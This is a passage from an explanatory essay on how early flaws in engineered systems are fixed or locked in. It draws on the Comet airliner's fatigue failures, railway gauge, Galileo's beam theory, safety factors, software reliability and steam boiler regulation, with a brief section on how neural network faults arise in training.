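# How early imperfections in engineered systems are refined or persist as technologies mature

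## What an early imperfection is and what can become of it

The first versions of a technology usually contain errors, crude approximations and choices poorly suited to their purpose. Engineers correct many of these as they gain experience, but others last for generations. Economists, historians and reliability engineers have each studied part of this process. It now also matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), where developers often build new systems on the data, methods and outputs of older ones.

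Two cases from transport lie near the extremes. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners to carry paying passengers, broke up over the Mediterranean. *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report of the court of inquiry, traced the first loss to fatigue in the wall of the pressurised cabin, where cracks had grown in the metal under repeated loading. The maker, de Havilland, set about lowering the stresses in the cabin, and redesigned Comets went back into passenger service. By contrast, the railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches (1.435 metres), which the engineer George Stephenson took from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, is still used by trains running at 300 kilometres per hour. According to *Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, most engineers would have preferred a broader gauge.

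Whether an imperfection has gone depends partly on how broadly one describes it. De Havilland dealt with one weakness in the Comet, but fatigue went on destroying aircraft of other types. Slides from the FAA's *Fuselage Structural Integrity Forum* (2011), where the US aviation regulator reviewed the history of its fatigue rules, list a change in 1956 after the Comet and further changes in 1978, 1998 and 2011, as later accidents exposed the limits of each approach.

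### Three kinds of imperfection

An early imperfection is an error, a crude approximation or a poorly suited choice in the first versions of a technology. A choice is not imperfect just because it is old. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis give the example of someone who parts their hair on the left on a whim and keeps the parting for life, with no disadvantage. When a lasting choice does have disadvantages, it helps to ask what the people who made it knew at the time.

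Some imperfections are mistakes by the standards of their own day, because the people responsible knew how to do better or could have found out. De Havilland's rules, for instance, required a written note, with the design department's approval, for any crack that arose during manufacture. On one of the lost Comets, someone had drilled a small hole at each end of a crack at the corner of a window to stop it spreading, but the inquiry could find no note for it. The aircraft did not break at that point, but the firm had apparently failed to follow its own procedure.

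Others are deliberate approximations, which a designer accepts because a better figure is out of reach or because a safety margin or a test should make up for the error. De Havilland's engineers calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the corners of the Comet's windows, in a material that would break at about 65,000. Their figure was in effect an average across two or three inches of metal. They did not trust any available method to give the peak, and they wanted the figure only for designing test pieces. The inquiry's technical assessors later concluded that the peak was probably above 40,000. The rough figure became dangerous because the tests that should have made up for its error also gave false reassurance.

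A choice can also be sound at the start and become unsuitable when conditions change. The QWERTY keyboard is a possible example. According to the economist Paul David, whose account Puffert summarises, its designers arranged the letters partly to reduce jamming in an early typewriter that soon went out of use. The arrangement outlasted both the machine and that reason for using it. People have long disputed how much worse it is than the alternatives.

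Real faults do not always fit neatly into one category, and the Comet's main fault is an example. Wanhill, Molent and Barter note in their review of structural failures that aircraft designers of the 1930s concentrated on static strength, the ability to bear a single heavy load, and gave fatigue little or no attention. De Havilland did consider fatigue, but it wrongly believed that a cabin which survived twice its working pressure undamaged would not fail by fatigue in service. The Air Registration Board, which set British airworthiness requirements, made the same mistake. Yet the Comet also cruised at about double the height of other airliners of its time, with a pressure difference across the cabin wall about 50 per cent greater than usual, so the firm was applying an accepted method in conditions where nobody had much experience of it. The court held that de Havilland had followed what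 then passed for good engineering practice.

Liebowitz and Margolis separate outcomes that look inferior only in hindsight from outcomes that people could have recognised and avoided at the time, and they regard only the avoidable ones as a failure of the process. On the court's reading, the Comet's cabin belongs to the first group. The two kinds of error have different remedies. A stricter inspector could have insisted on the missing note, but when the industry does not yet have the knowledge to recognise an error, it can only learn from tests or from use.

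### Four fates

Whatever its origin, an imperfection can end up in one of four states:

- Removed: engineers eliminate the cause. The exhaust from the Comet's engines buffeted the sides of the cabin and cracked the skin, so de Havilland planned to angle the jet pipes away from the cabin on later aircraft.
- Worked around: engineers add something that offsets the effects and leave the cause in place. Until the jet pipes changed, de Havilland repaired the cracked skin and put in extra rivets, while the exhaust went on striking it.
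- Latent: the fault is present but has not yet caused a failure that anyone noticed. The high stress at the Comet's window corners was there when passenger services began in May 1952, and investigators measured it only after the crashes of 1954.
- Locked in: no single user or maker gains by leaving the established choice, even if a better one exists. Railway gauge is the usual example.

A fault can pass from one state to another. The damage from the jet exhaust began as a latent fault, was discovered in service, was worked around with repairs and then became a candidate for removal. The repairs worked well, and the inquiry recorded no further trouble where de Havilland had made them. The firm still considered it unsatisfactory to fly aircraft that it knew were likely to crack in this way. A less careful maker might have stopped at the repairs, because a successful workaround removes much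 of the pressure to deal with the cause.

Latent faults also make a technology's record hard to interpret. A clean record may mean that a fault has been removed or only that it has not yet caused an accident. The British Overseas Airways Corporation's Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours, or roughly ten million miles, by the time they stopped flying in April 1954. Those hours were spread over many aircraft, so the total was a poor measure of fatigue, which depends on how many times each cabin has been pressurised.

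A single railway can contain all four states at once. Its first rails and wagons wore out long ago, and their defects went with them, but its gauge remains. Where the line meets one of a different gauge, crews may have to move freight from one set of wagons to another. According to Puffert's *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History*, such breaks of gauge are still a costly obstacle to trade in countries such as India and Australia. A new type of axle on the same line may also have a weakness that no inspector has found.

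### Components, designs and standards

How hard an imperfection is to remove depends a good deal on where it is. A component fault is one item's departure from its drawings, and the owner can repair or replace the item. A design fault is in the drawings, so every copy has it, and the maker has to change the design and then modify or withdraw the copies already in use. A fault in a shared standard affects equipment that many makers and owners have built to fit together.

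The Comet inquiry shows what can happen when engineers mistake a design fault for a component fault. Workers had found three cracks in the reinforcing plates around the aerial windows of one aircraft and treated them as component faults by drilling holes a sixteenth of an inch across. Ordinary practice allowed this for small cracks in lightly stressed metal. The design put the metal around those windows under high stress, so the court judged the repair inappropriate, though it did not blame the firm for not knowing the stresses. As a safeguard, the general practice in aviation at the time was to treat a crack that kept spreading after repair as a major concern that might call for a radical change in the design.

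Changing a shared standard takes more coordination than a change at either of the other levels. Wheels have to fit the track, as Puffert explains, and railways almost never replace all their track and rolling stock together, so new wagons must fit old rails and new rails must fit old wagons. The gauge has therefore outlasted all the gauge-specific equipment of the early nineteenth century. A company that wanted to convert would have to pay for the physical work, and it would lose its connection with neighbouring lines unless they agreed to convert too. Reaching that agreement would add to the cost.

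The cost of change tends to rise from component to design to standard, mainly because more people have to act together. But an isolated railway can change its gauge without anyone else's agreement, and redesigning an airliner may well cost more than amending a standard with a handful of users.

### Two claims about what time does

One common view is that early errors are smoothed out as a technology matures. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, argues for a version of this view, drawing on AI Impacts' research into the history of technology. He writes that first versions are almost always terrible. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to carry a message of a few hundred characters and failed completely after three weeks. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not produce enough to save its first patient. Improvement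 then tends to come quickly. The highest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, and about every six months for more than fifteen years after the invention of the laser in 1960. Korzekwa's explanation is that the builders of a first version concentrate on making it work at all, which leaves many easy improvements for later, and that these are easier to spot once the device is in use.

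He acknowledges that his examples came from a search that favoured technologies with clear measures of progress and that he did not test the patterns statistically. He put the chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong at roughly 50 per cent. His evidence of rising performance also does not establish that the original faults have gone. Locomotives, for example, became far faster and stronger while still running on Stephenson's gauge.

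Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made a similar argument about AI. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted, he recommended "early and frequent contact with reality" as a way to avoid prediction errors that would otherwise go undetected. The argument relies on a correction loop, in which someone notices a fault, traces its cause, changes the design and applies the change to the systems in use. If any of those steps fails, more contact with reality may bring more failures without improving the design.

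The opposing claim is that early choices determine what follows. Economists call this path dependence: an outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. A choice made for temporary reasons can then outlast those reasons. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this happens but dispute how often it does harm. They argue that people who can foresee a better outcome have a motive to steer towards it, and often a way to profit from doing so. Where nobody does, the cost of changing may exceed the benefit, which would make the apparently inferior choice the best one available. Puffert replies that the people involved usually could not have foreseen the better outcome in time.

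Both claims can be true of one technology, since faults in its cabin walls and faults in its connecting standards can have different outcomes. The claims conflict when applied to the same fault. In that case, the useful evidence is whether people can see the fault, whether anyone has the power to change it, and how much the change would cost.

### Neural networks and how they acquire faults

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each value in one layer affects the values in the next. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had 175 billion weights, according to Fortune (2022). The weights typically start as random values and are adjusted by training, rather than chosen one by one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage for a language model, software gives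 the network a passage of text, and the network computes a probability for each word that might come next. The software then changes the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. Later stages, called post-training, shape how the model behaves. Developers may train it further on examples they have chosen, or use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to favour responses that receive high scores. A model generation is one released version in a developer's series, such as GPT-3 or GPT-4.

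An engineer who draws a window corner too sharply can find the line on the drawing and alter it, but a fault in a system built this way is spread across a great many numerical weights, with no single line of code to correct. GPT-3 produced sexist, racist and Islamophobic text, which Fortune attributed to its training on material from the internet and books, and it also made up answers to factual questions. No programmer had written an instruction to do either. The weights had come to reproduce patterns in the training text, and the training had rewarded likely continuations whether or not they were true. Human designers can still make ordinary mistakes in choosing the training text, the layout of the network and the scoring, but the resulting faults are also spread across the weights. Developers therefore usually try to remove faults by more training. OpenAI responded to GPT-3's faults with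 InstructGPT, which began with the same kind of pretraining and was then trained further on human demonstrations and ratings. Because the same weights contribute to many abilities, training that reduces one fault can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

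## Why approximate designs usually work, and where they do not

De Havilland estimated the stress at the Comet's windows only roughly, which was ordinary practice. Most engineering calculations are approximate, and most of the structures and machines based on them still work. An early error can remain harmless as long as the design has enough margin to cover it.

Henry Petroski, later a professor of civil engineering, bought a slide rule accurate to about three significant figures when he entered engineering school in 1959. According to Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch*, he saw no disadvantage in that limit, because the data behind a calculation are seldom better than approximations. Computers have not made the data much more precise. Duke University's course notes *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026) describe the standard strengths and loads that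 authorities set for designers as values rounded to two or three figures.

The claim that engineering is largely approximate holds best for quantities engineers must measure or predict, such as the strength of a steel or the weight of snow on a roof. It is weaker for things that have to match. Wagon wheels set for one track gauge will not run on another, and a single wrong instruction can stop a computer program.

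### Models, tolerances and safety factors

Engineers start with an idealised model that leaves out most of the real object. The standard model of a bending beam, for example, treats a solid body as a line. It assumes that the beam is much longer than it is deep or wide, and that flat slices across it stay flat as it bends (*A New Framework for Unidimensional Structures Based on Generalised Continua*, 2025). These assumptions are nearly true for a floor joist but inaccurate for a short, thick block.

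A tolerance is the amount by which a finished part may differ from its drawing. Suppose a shaft should measure 20.00 millimetres across and its hole 20.05, each give or take 0.02. The gap between them will be between 0.01 and 0.09 millimetres, so any shaft fits any hole and nobody has to match pairs. A design that needs tighter tolerances than a factory can hold loses this advantage. General Electric's new refrigerator compressor of 1986 needed tighter tolerances than any mass-produced machine had, according to Invention & Technology. The company also cut short the life tests and ignored a technician's warnings about overheating. It later had to replace more than a million compressors, at a cost of about $450 million.

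A safety factor is the ratio of the load a part can bear to the load its designer expects it to bear. Typical values are about 2 for the structural members of a building, 3.5 to 4 for pressure vessels and 1.5 for much of an aircraft's structure. Extra strength adds weight, which is a bigger problem for aircraft, so aircraft makers accept a smaller factor and rely more on inspection and quality control.

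### Galileo's beam

Galileo's *Two New Sciences* of 1638 contains an influential theory of strength that was wrong by a factor of three. It deals with a rod sticking straight out of a wall, with a weight at its free end. Galileo wrote that a rod that could bear a direct pull of a thousand pounds would break under fifty pounds hung this way.

He treated the bar as a lever turning about its lower edge, where it enters the wall, and assumed that every fibre across the break resists with its full strength, as it would in a direct pull. If a rectangular bar has width b, depth h and tensile strength σ (the greatest pull per unit of area that the material can bear), the total resistance is σbh. This resistance acts, on average, at a height of h/2 above the pivot, so the bending strength is σbh × h/2, or σbh²/2.

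In the later theory the bar turns about its middle. The fibres at the top stretch, those at the bottom shorten by the same amount, and those halfway down keep their length. The stress grows in proportion to the distance from the middle, so when a brittle bar begins to break, only the topmost fibres have reached σ. The average stress in the upper half is σ/2 over an area of bh/2, which gives a pull of σbh/4. The lower half supplies an equal push, and the two forces act 2h/3 apart, so the bending strength is σbh/4 × 2h/3, or σbh²/6.

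Galileo's figures of 1,000 pounds and 50 pounds fit his rule for a bar ten times as long as it is deep. For a brittle bar with those proportions and a square cross-section, the later theory gives a breaking weight of about 17 pounds rather than 50.

But both formulas contain bh², and the conclusions that depend only on that term are still correct. Galileo showed that a ruler is stronger on edge than lying flat, by the ratio of its width to its thickness. Under either theory, a ruler 30 millimetres wide and 3 millimetres thick is ten times as strong on edge. He was also right that the strength of a cylinder of fixed length grows as the cube of its diameter. Large structures are therefore weaker in proportion to their weight. If a builder doubles every dimension of a bar, the bending effect of its own weight rises sixteenfold, but its strength rises only eightfold.

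Galileo's error took 75 years to correct. According to *The history of the theory of beam bending* (2008), a post on the engineering blog Newton Excel Bach, people noticed that beams broke well below the loads he predicted. In 1686, Edme Mariotte's alternative was published. He first assumed that the stress fell from σ at the top of the beam to zero at the base. He then moved the point of zero stress to the middle but made a mistake in the calculation, and his result, σbh²/3, was still twice the correct value. Antoine Parent derived σbh²/6 in 1713, but few people noticed. *A New Framework for Unidimensional Structures* instead credits the correction to Jacob Bernoulli, who introduced the idea of curvature into the study of elastic bodies. Leonardo da Vinci had correctly described the stretching and shortening in the 1490s, but he had no way to calculate strength, and his manuscript lay unrecognised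 in Madrid until 1967.

A correct derivation did not immediately replace the earlier formulas. Newton Excel Bach quotes the engineering historian Jacques Heyman as writing that none of the three coefficients agreed with tests, and that 1/2 seemed better for stone and 1/3 for wood, while the correct 1/6 looked useless. Around 1800, the standard text of the École Polytechnique, the French engineering school, still gave Galileo's formula for stone.

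The blog suggests that Charles-Augustin de Coulomb, who compared the formulas in 1773, may have calculated the strength of stone from bending tests by using Galileo's formula in reverse. This is a guess, since Heyman gives no details of the experiments. If it is right, it would explain how a wrong formula could pass its tests. Suppose a builder breaks a sample beam, calculates the material's strength σ from Galileo's formula, and uses the same formula to design a beam twice as deep. The calculated σ is a third of the true value, but the formula overestimates the beam's strength by a factor of three, so the errors cancel and the builder correctly predicts that the deeper beam will be four times as strong.

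The errors cancel only if the beam is similar in shape to the samples used to measure σ. Galileo's method overestimates the strength of a round bar by a factor of four, so a value of σ from rectangular samples would make round bars look a third stronger than they are. If a builder measured σ by a direct pull, the errors would not cancel. A rectangular beam designed with a safety factor of 4 would then have a real factor of about 1.3 and would stand. One designed with a factor of 2 would break at two-thirds of its expected load. A structure based on a wrong theory can therefore be safe if tests or a large enough safety margin compensate for the error.

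### How much a margin is worth

A safety factor alone does not give the chance of failure. As Chakraborty, in *Introduction to Structural Reliability*, points out, two structures with the same factor can have different failure probabilities. The result also depends on how much strength and load vary, and the reliability index takes that variation into account:

β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

Here μR and μS are the mean strength and mean load, and σR and σS are the standard deviations of strength and load, which measure how widely each varies (σ no longer stands for tensile strength). The index is the average gap between strength and load, measured in standard deviations of that gap. UBC's *The Basic Reliability Problem* (2024), a set of lecture slides, credits the index to a 1969 paper by C. A. Cornell.

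A design might have a mean strength of 150 and a mean load of 100, with standard deviations of 15 and 12. The gap between strength and load then averages 50. If the two are independent, the gap's standard deviation is √(225 + 144), or about 19.2, and β, the average gap divided by its standard deviation, is about 2.6. If both also follow the normal distribution, the load will exceed the strength about 0.5 per cent of the time. GeoPrac's *LRFD for Geotech* (2007) gives 2.3 to 3.5 as the usual target β for bridge substructures, so this design would fall towards the lower end.

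The table shows what happens to the same design when some of the figures are wrong.

| Actual conditions | Mean load | Standard deviations (strength, load) | β | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the designer assumed | 100 | 15, 12 | 2.6 | 0.5% |
| Strength and load vary twice as much | 100 | 30, 24 | 1.3 | 10% |
| Load 10% higher and 20% more variable | 110 | 15, 14.4 | 1.9 | 2.7% |
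| Load 20% higher | 120 | 15, 12 | 1.6 | 6% |

An error of a fifth in the mean load makes failure about thirteen times as likely. The margin means the structure will probably still stand, but the calculated 0.5 per cent chance of failure was far too low. The third case follows an exercise in Duke University's notes on how much more consistent the strength would have to be to restore the original reliability. With these numbers, the maker would have to cut the standard deviation of the strength from 15 to about 5.4.

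A larger margin would help, but it would cost more to build. In Duke University's notes, the best design is the one with the lowest total of building cost plus the cost of failure multiplied by its probability. In their illustration, the total is lowest at an index of 2.7, beyond which extra strength costs more than it saves. This result depends on the failure probability, which, as the table shows, is sensitive to small errors in the assumed load.

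A load model can also assume the wrong kind of load. Every case in the table treats the load as a single push of uncertain size. But a metal cabin can weaken a little each time a crew pressurises it, and no mean and standard deviation for a single push can describe that danger.

### Where small errors have large effects

Engineers who rely on margins assume that small errors have small effects. A beam 2 per cent thinner than specified should be slightly weaker, and a modest reserve of strength covers the difference. In some physical systems, under certain conditions, small errors can have large effects.

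Resonance is the best-known case. A structure pushed once swings at its natural frequency, and a load that repeats at nearly that frequency adds to each swing. In a simple structure with little friction, the movement is roughly 1/(1 − r²) times what a steady load of the same size would cause, where r is the load's frequency divided by the natural frequency. At r = 0.5 the multiplier is 1.3, and at 0.9 it is about 5. At r = 1 only friction limits the movement, and with very light friction the multiplier can reach 50. An engineer who overestimates the natural frequency by about a tenth can therefore underestimate the movement almost tenfold.

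Automatic control can make unexpected vibration worse. After the Hubble space telescope was launched in 1990, its solar panels swayed as their supports expanded and contracted with each pass through the Earth's shadow. Its designers had not allowed for this. The program meant to steady the telescope made corrections that increased the vibration, according to Invention & Technology.

Buckling is the sideways collapse of a slender column under a load along its length. Any real column starts with a slight bow, which the load multiplies by 1/(1 − P/Pc), where P is the load and Pc is the critical load. The bow doubles at half the critical load, grows tenfold at 90 per cent and a hundredfold at 99 per cent. For a slender column, the critical load depends on shape, length and stiffness, so using a stronger steel of the same stiffness does not raise it. A column with a safety factor of 4 against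 crushing may have no margin against buckling.

In 1907, a railway bridge near Quebec collapsed during construction, killing 74 workmen. The suspected weakness was its large compression members. A reporter for the journal Engineering News found the material excellent and the workmanship good. He asked whether any experiment justified applying the rules for ordinary columns to "enormous, heavy, thick-plated pillars of steel".

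Engineers who know about resonance and buckling can still use margins against them. They keep a structure's natural frequency well away from the frequencies of the expected loads, and apply a safety factor to the critical buckling load as well as to the strength of the metal. The danger is greatest when a designer does not realise that the structure is close to one of these limits.

### Why software is different

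Software poses a harder problem because a small error anywhere in it may have a large effect. A computer stores numbers as rows of bits, each a 0 or a 1. In a 16-bit number, a mistake in the last bit changes the value by 1, while a mistake in the first can change it by 32,768. If an incorrect bit controls which part of a program runs next, the result may have nothing in common with the intended one.

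The computer scientist David Parnas set out the general argument in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), when he resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US plan for a defence against nuclear missiles. He began with continuous systems, such as beams and most traditional machines. These have "no hidden surprises", he wrote, because small changes in input always produce correspondingly small changes in output. If the parts stay within their normal operating range, analysis and a limited number of tests are enough to make the system reliable.

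Wordyard (2007), a writer's blog, explains the advantage by saying that an engineer who knows two points also knows something about what lies between them. If a shelf sags 2 millimetres under 10 kilograms and 4 under 20, the engineer can reasonably expect about 3 under 15. Correct answers from a program for two inputs do not support the same inference about an input between them, because the program may handle that input by a separate rule.

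The alternative is to test every case. Parnas observes that this was possible for older digital equipment, which had few states, and that computer hardware remains manageable because it repeats small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. Software has far more states and little repetition. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion pairs of inputs, and a machine checking a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years to check them all.

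Parnas's account of continuous systems is a little too generous. Resonance and buckling are continuous but still turn small errors into large ones, and some neural networks mislabel an image after tiny, deliberately chosen changes to it. His condition about the normal operating range deals with much of this in mechanical engineering, where designers often know which ranges to avoid. Digital circuits also have margins, so a voltage slightly below its proper value still counts as a 1. These margins protect the bits from electrical noise but do not help when a programmer has specified the wrong bits.

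Parnas accepted that software could still be reliable. Programmers can divide a program into small modules and analyse each one, or use logic in place of continuous mathematics. From 1977 the US Navy had him try such methods on a real aircraft program. The project was expected to take two to four years but was still running in 1985. He reported that the methods reduced errors and the need for testing but eliminated neither. He thought the software people depended on worked because programming was "a trial and error craft", in which testers and users found the mistakes and programmers corrected them.

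### What margins leave out

Petroski's *Galileo's Confirmation of a False Hypothesis* (2012) treats Galileo's beam as a model of design error in general. Petroski argues that every calculation of strength starts from an assumption about how the object will fail, and that greater precision does not help if that assumption is wrong. He made a related point about the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut, a complex frame of steel rods that collapsed under snow in 1978. Engineers seldom attempted such frames before computers could analyse them, and he warned that results to six or more figures could give engineers unwarranted confidence.

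Calculated failure probabilities usually leave out human mistakes as well. *Influence of human error on structural reliability* finds that most structural failures come from errors in design and construction rather than from unusually high loads or weak material. *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* questions how much safety factors matter, since by their nature they do not cover human error. But the structures that failed already had safety factors. If the factors work, they will have prevented most failures from ordinary variation in load and strength, so mistakes will cause a large share of the failures that remain. *Fundamental Postulate in Structural Safety* (1983) more usefully proposes stating a structure's safety as two separate numbers, one for the theoretical failure probability and one for its proneness to gross errors.

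Margins can also be justified where nobody can calculate the odds. Sven Ove Hansson's *Safe Design* distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are unknown or too imprecise. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that safety factors are indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability. A beam with twice the necessary strength will survive many overloads that its designer never imagined.

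Extra strength prevents only some kinds of failure. The Comet's cabin could hold twice its working pressure, which was a real margin against bursting but a poor guide to how well the cabin would resist fatigue. Stronger pipes also would not have corrected the misleading information that operators received at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light on the control panel indicated that a relief valve was shut while it stood open for more than two hours. The designer had wired the light to the electrical device that opened the valve, assuming that the valve would always close when the current stopped.

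In the mid-1960s the British structural engineer Alfred Pugsley proposed giving the chief engineer of any pioneering project a "sparring partner", a senior colleague with the same information and enough standing to make objections count. He thought a faulty doctrine adopted by a whole profession was even more dangerous, citing the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge, which collapsed in 1940. A sparring partner who had learned the same doctrine would probably have approved the design.

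## How failures lead to better designs

When a whole profession shares a wrong assumption, engineers are unlikely to find it by checking one another's work, and they often learn of it only when something breaks. Improving later designs then depends on every step of the correction process, from noticing the failure to spreading the change.

### The correction loop, step by step

A collapse or an explosion is easy to notice, but a near miss may leave no trace unless someone reports it. *Learning from 15 Failures*, a paper from Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers, therefore proposes a databank of near misses as well as accidents. It also suggests that engineers changed their practice after some of the fifteen failures partly because of publicity. *Learning from failure*, a guide from the Institution of Civil Engineers, lists indifference to warning signs as one factor that recurs in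 otherwise dissimilar accidents.

To trace a cause, investigators need wreckage or records, a way to test their ideas, and freedom to blame someone powerful. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies safety, writes in an article comparing early steam engines with software (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021) that owners and operators took most of the blame for boiler explosions and that critics rarely blamed the engineer who designed the engine. *Analysis of Structural Failures* (Blockley, 1977) found that human error of one kind or another dominated in 23 major structural accidents. But a designer's error and an operator's error need different remedies, so an inquiry that stops at "human error" may leave the design unchanged.

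Changing the design takes a workable alternative and someone to pay for it. In the 1970s, at least 65 large panes fell from the Hancock Tower in Boston while it was under construction. Tests showed that the wrong type of glass was the cause, and the manufacturer had to replace all 10,344 windows at a cost of $7 million, according to *Engineering*, a prize essay from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

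The change then has to reach everyone else. Leveson describes how corrections gradually enter specifications, codes, regulations and ordinary good practice, and calls this a very slow way to accumulate knowledge. Codes mostly govern new designs, so systems already in use need retrofits, and operators may need retraining. Codes also go out of date. The *Titanic* carried 20 lifeboats, more than British rules required in 1912 but fewer than the 48 it needed. Those rules dated from 1894, and the ship was four times larger than the largest class they covered.

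### Steam boilers

James Watt's engines used low-pressure steam, and he opposed higher pressures because he feared explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, other makers built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and economical, and fitted them to steamboats. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour, killing 13 people. Members of the House of Representatives discussed barring high-pressure engines from steamboats but had almost no information to go on, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. A ban might have been the wrong remedy. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) notes that explosions of lower-pressure boilers had injured more people until then.

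The government then paid for research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team from the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran experiments on steam and blew up test boilers in a quarry. The team showed that water in an overheated boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen, which disproved some engineers' theory that hydrogen from the water was exploding. They also found that the more water they injected into a boiler full of very hot steam, the further the pressure fell, contrary to a popular theory that the water flashed into vapour and burst the boiler. The experiments also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

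These results spread slowly. The report appeared in the institute's journal, but only 500 separate copies were printed, and few people on the rivers knew of it. A second government report, which quoted the first at length, came out in 1849 in 10,000 copies. Even so, around 1860 Scientific American was still citing a single explosion in Chicago as evidence against one of the rival theories. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) listed 1,046 explosions and 4,076 deaths, and Marten thought many of the recorded causes were doubtless wrong.

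Steamboat owners made some repairs before engineers had a full theory of boiler explosions. Boatmen knew that explosions tended to follow low water in the boiler, and most happened at or near docks. The pump that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did, while the crew kept the fires burning to save time. The water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. In the years before 1852, many owners fitted a "doctor pump", which could feed the boiler while the boat was standing still. Two earlier safety devices, valves to release excess pressure and lead plugs meant to melt when a boiler overheated, had worked less well. Engineers did not fully understand what happened inside a boiler, and operators had an incentive to override the devices to get more work done.

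Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838. Inspectors had to examine boilers twice a year, but the law gave them no criteria, and their only pay for the work was a $5 fee from the boat owner for each inspection. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. A second law, in 1852, created a federal inspection service with the power to order changes and to license engineers. Its inspectors tested each boiler every year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level.

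Langlois and colleagues combined records of explosions on the western rivers with traffic estimates. The table shows averages of their annual rates. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1830–39 | 27 | 292 |
| 1840–49 | 10 | 77 |
| 1850–52 | 8 | 119 |
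| 1853–60 | 2 | 28 |

Steamboat traffic grew about 55-fold between 1825 and 1860, so the public went on reading about disasters while each journey became safer. The explosion rate had already fallen by more than three-quarters by the 1840s, before any effective law. Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the 1838 law but a clear drop in the rate after 1852.

The 1852 law did not cover locomotives or factory boilers, which continued to explode. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, reports an insurer's count of 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. Users also kept raising the pressure, from a typical rating of 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, which puts the number of explosions in the 1880s at more than 2,000. Britain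 began enforcing high standards late in the century. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people there and 383 in the United States, though these totals are not adjusted for the number of boilers in each country.

In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. The state adopted boiler rules soon afterwards, and ASME issued the first edition of its national Boiler Code in 1914. Some manufacturers objected to limits on pressure, and one accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. The code had no legal force until governments adopted it. According to ASME, 49 US states and every Canadian province have since put parts of it into law.

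Boiler and pressure vessel accidents killed 127 people across North America in the ten years to about 2001, according to ACHR News' *Boiler accident reports*. That is just under 13 deaths a year, compared with 259 in the United States alone in 1880, even though the later count covers more kinds of equipment and a much bigger population. Both the code and the switch from steam engines to electric motors in most factories contributed to this fall.

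Inspection had limits too. Farm Collector reprints a report from *American Machinist* of a well-made, carefully kept boiler that blew to pieces at its usual pressure. The dead included the insurance company's inspector, who had been in the boiler room for no more than five minutes.

### The Comet

Investigators found the cause of the Comet crashes within months, but only after a first fix had failed. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard, and the airline stopped its Comet flights. With little wreckage to study, engineers modified the fleet against every cause they could think of, and passenger services resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet broke up south of Naples, killing 21. None of the modifications had dealt with the actual cause, which was metal fatigue in the cabin.

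The government gave the investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment, its research centre at Farnborough. Engineers there built a water tank around the cabin of another Comet, leaving the wings sticking out. They filled the tank and the cabin with water, then pumped more into the cabin until the pressure difference matched that of a flight at cruising height, and let it out again. At the same time, jacks bent the wings to imitate the loads of flight. Compressed air would have blown the cabin apart when it failed, but water stores very little energy under pressure, so the engineers could see where a crack had begun.

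The aircraft had made 1,221 pressurised flights before it went into the tank, and its cabin burst after another 1,836 simulated flights. Engineers found signs of fatigue at the corner of a window. The Comet lost near Elba had made only 1,290 pressurised flights and the other 900, but fatigue lives vary widely even between identical parts, so the tank result was consistent with both crashes. The Royal Navy had also been raising wreckage near Elba. A piece of the cabin roof showed fatigue at the corner of an aerial window, which confirmed the cause of the first loss. The second aircraft lay in water too deep for recovery, so the court could only infer that it had failed in the same way.

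Investigators also had to explain why de Havilland's test cabin had survived about 18,000 pressurisations. Before that test, the firm had loaded the same section to twice its working pressure to prove its strength. The overload permanently stretched the metal at the window corners. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed those corners, which helped them resist the later cycles. No Comet in service had been overloaded this way. A single overload is a reasonable check on a boiler, where the main concern is whether the metal can still hold the pressure, but it made the Comet test cabin last longer than the aircraft it was supposed to represent.

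De Havilland had considered how repeated pressurisation in airline service would affect its aircraft, and had tested for it. *The Role of Failure in Engineering Design*, a textbook chapter, nevertheless states that nobody had foreseen these effects and that the designers could have avoided the problem by thinking about how airlines would use the aircraft. The chapter's criticism of laboratory tests that did not mimic service is better founded.

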